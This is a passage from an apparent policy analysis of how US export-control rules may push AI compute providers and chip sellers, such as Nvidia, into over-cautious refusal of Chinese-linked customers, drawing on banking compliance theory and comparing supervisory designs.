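Four conditions encourage defensive compliance at banks: penalties only for doing too little, an uncertain standard, a lack of feedback, and customers who bring in little profit.

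Penalties look at least as one-sided for compute. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties for export violations are rising and that pending legislation could raise fines further. A data centre that serves large Chinese customers without a licence could also lose access to new chips. That may be worse than a fine, because the data centre would soon have little that anyone wants to rent. Refusing a lawful customer carries no comparable penalty. The closest is China's threat of countermeasures over the rule, which a small provider with no business in China can probably ignore.

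The standard is clearer than a bank's on the size of an order and the customer's headquarters, but vaguer elsewhere. There is not yet a body of cases on what counts as "robust" due diligence or as "knowledge" of a customer's parent company. The Bureau also issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so providers had no chance to ask about it beforehand. For now, uncertainty about the standard is probably greater than in banking, where firms at least have examination manuals to copy. It should lessen as the Bureau decides licence applications, provided other companies can learn the reasons.

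The 2024 draft on checks by American cloud providers would have left even more to judgement. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that the draft nominally let a provider fit its programme to its size and risks, but then listed many minimum requirements. A provider would also have had to drop a foreign reseller if keeping it "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use, and every reseller increases that risk a little. The firm called such decisions "highly qualitative judgments" and thought providers would struggle to turn them into contracts and procedures. The firm's opinion isn't evidence of what providers would have done, but a cautious provider could have avoided these decisions by having no foreign resellers.

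Compute providers get less feedback than banks do. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), also published by CSIS, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. CSIS's account of penalties reports that government-led training has slowed. A provider does have one advantage over a bank in that it can sometimes confirm who owns a customer, and a licence decision gives it a definite answer about that customer. But it will almost never learn whether a customer it refused would have done harm.

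### What a customer is worth

The low profit from marginal customers is where the comparison with banking is least straightforward. Write π for the profit a customer brings, p for the chance that it has a hidden Chinese parent, d for the chance that the authorities find out, and L for what the provider then loses. The provider does better to refuse when p is above

p* = π / (d × L).

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, a customer with 758 H100s pays about $13 million a year. If a tenth of that is profit, d is 50%, and losing access to new chips would cost the provider $500 million, then p* is about 0.5%. The provider would therefore turn away a customer with a 1% chance of being a problem. For a customer a hundred times larger, p* is 52%, so the provider would keep it even if that chance were close to 50%.

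A single large customer can provide most of a compute provider's revenue. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, once accounted for 73% of the revenue of Nscale, a London company that rents out chips in Norway and Iceland, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. Nscale now needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer has good reason to seek a licence, and would be tempted to interpret doubtful facts in the customer's favour.

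The formula assumes that refusing a customer leaves the chips idle. When other customers are waiting, the provider loses only the difference between what the refused customer and the replacement would pay. If the replacement for the $13 million customer paid 2% less, refusal would cost $260,000 and p* would fall to about 0.1%. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeded supply at the end of November 2026. So refusing customers is cheaper for a busy compute provider than for most banks. It becomes more expensive when all providers refuse the same customers at once. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, went up for sale after the rule took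 effect, and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% within a month.

Confidentiality also makes providers more likely to refuse customers. A provider that cannot look at a customer's job must trust the customer, demand to see the work or turn the customer away, and for a small account turning the customer away takes the least time.

Each refusal matters more because there are few suppliers. The importer can try another bank if one rejects it, but if Nvidia sets a condition for everyone who buys its chips, a rejected customer will meet the same condition at the next provider. But a supervisor could get to know a few large providers well and answer their questions individually, which no bank supervisor can do for thousands of banks.

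### Predictions and early signs

If the comparison with banking holds, the following should happen, though it is too early to tell whether most of these predictions are right.

- Providers and chip sellers will refuse Chinese-owned customers even where the law lets them do the business.
- They will hold customers with unclear owners to orders well below the legal threshold.
- If a government requires reports on suspicious use, most reports will describe ordinary work.
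- Small customers will have to reveal what they are computing, while large ones negotiate their way out of it.
- Providers will ask too few questions of their largest customers.

The first prediction already has some support. In early November, before the rule, Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). A week after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were telling providers that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. That condition is much stricter than the law, which lets a provider with one Chinese customer rent that customer 700 H100s without a licence and apply for permission to rent it more.

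The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports a similar case involving whole countries. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American parents if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Nvidia reportedly told the manufacturers that build its servers to stop all shipments to the four South-east Asian countries. If the halt covers American-owned data centres there, it goes well beyond the rule. However, it may be a pause of a few weeks while Nvidia works out the paperwork, which would be ordinary prudence.

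These accounts come from unnamed people quoted in the press, and the rule cannot be the whole explanation. The 51% condition came before the rule, although Nvidia may have anticipated it. Nvidia was also under political pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American policymakers suspected of passing chips to China. A company under that pressure might refuse Chinese business even if the rule were perfectly clear.

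Nvidia's condition was an uncertain standard. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian report based on the Financial Times, explains that Nvidia issued no document and passed the requirement on orally through its sales and regional offices. A provider that heard "51%" from a salesman could not easily tell how Nvidia would count a customer with mixed ownership, so the safe course was to have fewer Chinese customers than the requirement allowed.

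Caution has spread beyond compute providers to the banks that finance data centres. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion, for data centres serving Chinese technology companies, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Banks want clauses about export controls before they lend. No deal had reportedly collapsed. At most part of the delay is defensive, because lenders also have an ordinary commercial reason to worry about a borrower that may lose its main tenant.

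There is less evidence on the other predictions. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, so that linked sites are not counted together. Providers could then keep those customers in smaller blocks, a milder response than refusing them. Nvidia now reportedly asks providers for a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates chips. This only partly fits the prediction about workloads, because the list names the customers but does not show what they compute. It does give Nvidia commercially valuable information about its buyers' businesses, which smaller providers are in no position to withhold.

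No general duty to report suspicious use is in force, so nobody can count excess reports. They might arise under a rule like the 2024 draft, which would have required providers to report training runs whatever the customer intended. Gilbert + Tobin thought the draft's definition of a risky model would cover most large language models. In Takáts's terms, the provider would have had no reason to hold back weak reports, and the government would have received a list of nearly everyone training a language model.

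Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed may turn out to be a case of neglect. Johnson relays reports that the two companies made $12 billion in deals for chips, some of which may have gone to China. So far these are suspicions, but if investigators confirm that chips went to China and find that Nvidia missed obvious signs, Nvidia will appear to have asked too little of a large customer.

Some evidence also suggests that companies want more detailed instructions. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added due diligence procedures for chip manufacturing in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, and said it was responding to requests from the public.

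### Three designs

A government that wanted providers to check their customers could rely on fixed rules, judgement, or both. Suppose a two-year-old translation-software company in Singapore asks the Norwegian provider for 900 H100s for six months. A Chinese company owns 45% of it and its two founders own the rest. The order is worth about $7.9 million and comes to 14.2 million TPP, above the November threshold. The customer encrypts its jobs.

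If the law uses only fixed rules, it lists the documents to collect and defines a parent as a company that owns more than half of another. The provider confirms the 45% stake and accepts the order. An examiner can check the same papers in an hour.

The best argument for this design is that it works with today's supervisors. An inexperienced official can apply it, two officials will reach the same answer, and the provider gains nothing by asking for more than the list requires. But the answer may be wrong, because the provider would have no duty to ask whether the Chinese shareholder appoints most of the directors or has lent the company all its money. The design also has the weaknesses of any fixed limit, since customers could arrange stakes of 49% and the chip threshold would become outdated.

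Under **risk-based duties with supervisory discretion**, the provider itself rates the customer's risk. It notices the minority stake, asks for the shareholders' agreement and finds that the Chinese company appoints two of the five directors. It also asks why translation needs 900 chips. It then has to decide whether to serve the customer, and a supervisor may judge that decision a year later.

Discretion suits a technology that changes quickly. A provider may be the first to see customers splitting their work in a new way, and it can respond the same week. A supervisor can raise the matter at the next examination without waiting for a new regulation. The Bureau has weakened this argument a little by showing how fast it can write rules. It announced the November rule on the 16th and put it into force on the 19th. But a company with three days to comply with a new rule is not much better off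 than one that must guess what a supervisor wants.

The reply is that an inexperienced supervisor cannot use discretion well. It would have no past cases to compare with the translation company's and few similar providers to compare with this one. It would probably judge by what is easy to see, such as the customer's nationality and the amount of paperwork on file. Expecting this, the provider would decline the order and give up roughly $0.8 million in profit. FATF's caution about giving discretion to inexperienced sectors supports this argument.

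However, a supervisor that only checks lists will not learn to exercise judgment. A supervisor could start with practice examinations that carry no penalties, and publish its conclusions about each kind of customer with the names removed. The World Bank's advice to increase discretion in stages would suit this industry well.

One option is to set fixed rules above a threshold and allow limited discretion below it. The translation company is above the threshold, so the provider sends a fixed set of ownership documents to the authority, which must decide within, say, 30 days whether the 45% shareholder counts as a parent. The provider can rely on that decision. If the company had asked for 700 chips, which is below the threshold, the provider would have decided for itself. The minority stake would be on a short list of red flags, each with a question to ask, and the supervisor could object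 only if the provider had skipped the question or ignored the answer.

This focuses the supervisor's scarce expertise on a few large cases, and each decision adds to a body of precedent that the judgement-based design lacks. It also gives the provider a reason to keep the smaller customer. However, customers would order 750 chips to stay below the threshold. An understaffed authority could also miss its deadline repeatedly, and providers would then refuse customers near the threshold to avoid the wait.

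American policy already contains pieces of this design. An earlier rule requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless its designer has official approval or the factory can rebut the presumption in one of a few set ways. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule narrowed those ways. Under the 2024 draft, if the Commerce Department approved a provider's programme for detecting abuse, the provider could have been exempt from the standard identity checks and reserved closer verification for customers who raised red flags.

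The mixture looks the most suitable of the three while supervisors are inexperienced, but only if the authority answers promptly. If it doesn't, plain fixed rules would probably do less damage to honest customers but miss more of the dishonest ones.

### One standard in several countries

Any of these designs becomes harder to run when several governments apply it. Norway might treat the 45% shareholder as a parent because of its board seats, while Singapore might look only at whether it owns more than half. The translation company could then rent its chips in Singapore. Customers can move a training job more easily than a furniture business can move its bank account, since the job mostly needs chips, power and a connection. A provider with sites in both countries might instead apply the stricter reading everywhere and refuse the company in Singapore too.

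The Dutch and British decisions on app-based banks showed that banking has the same problem. But in banking, FATF at least evaluates countries against a common standard, and nothing comparable exists for compute.

The United States is meanwhile putting pressure on other governments. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November rule, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. That threat gives governments a reason to be stricter than the rule demands, just as a nervous supervisor gives a bank one. Governments also have little to guide them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule does not set out, country by country, the evidence for choosing the five. Malaysia, for example, cannot tell from the rule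 what it would have to change to come off the list.
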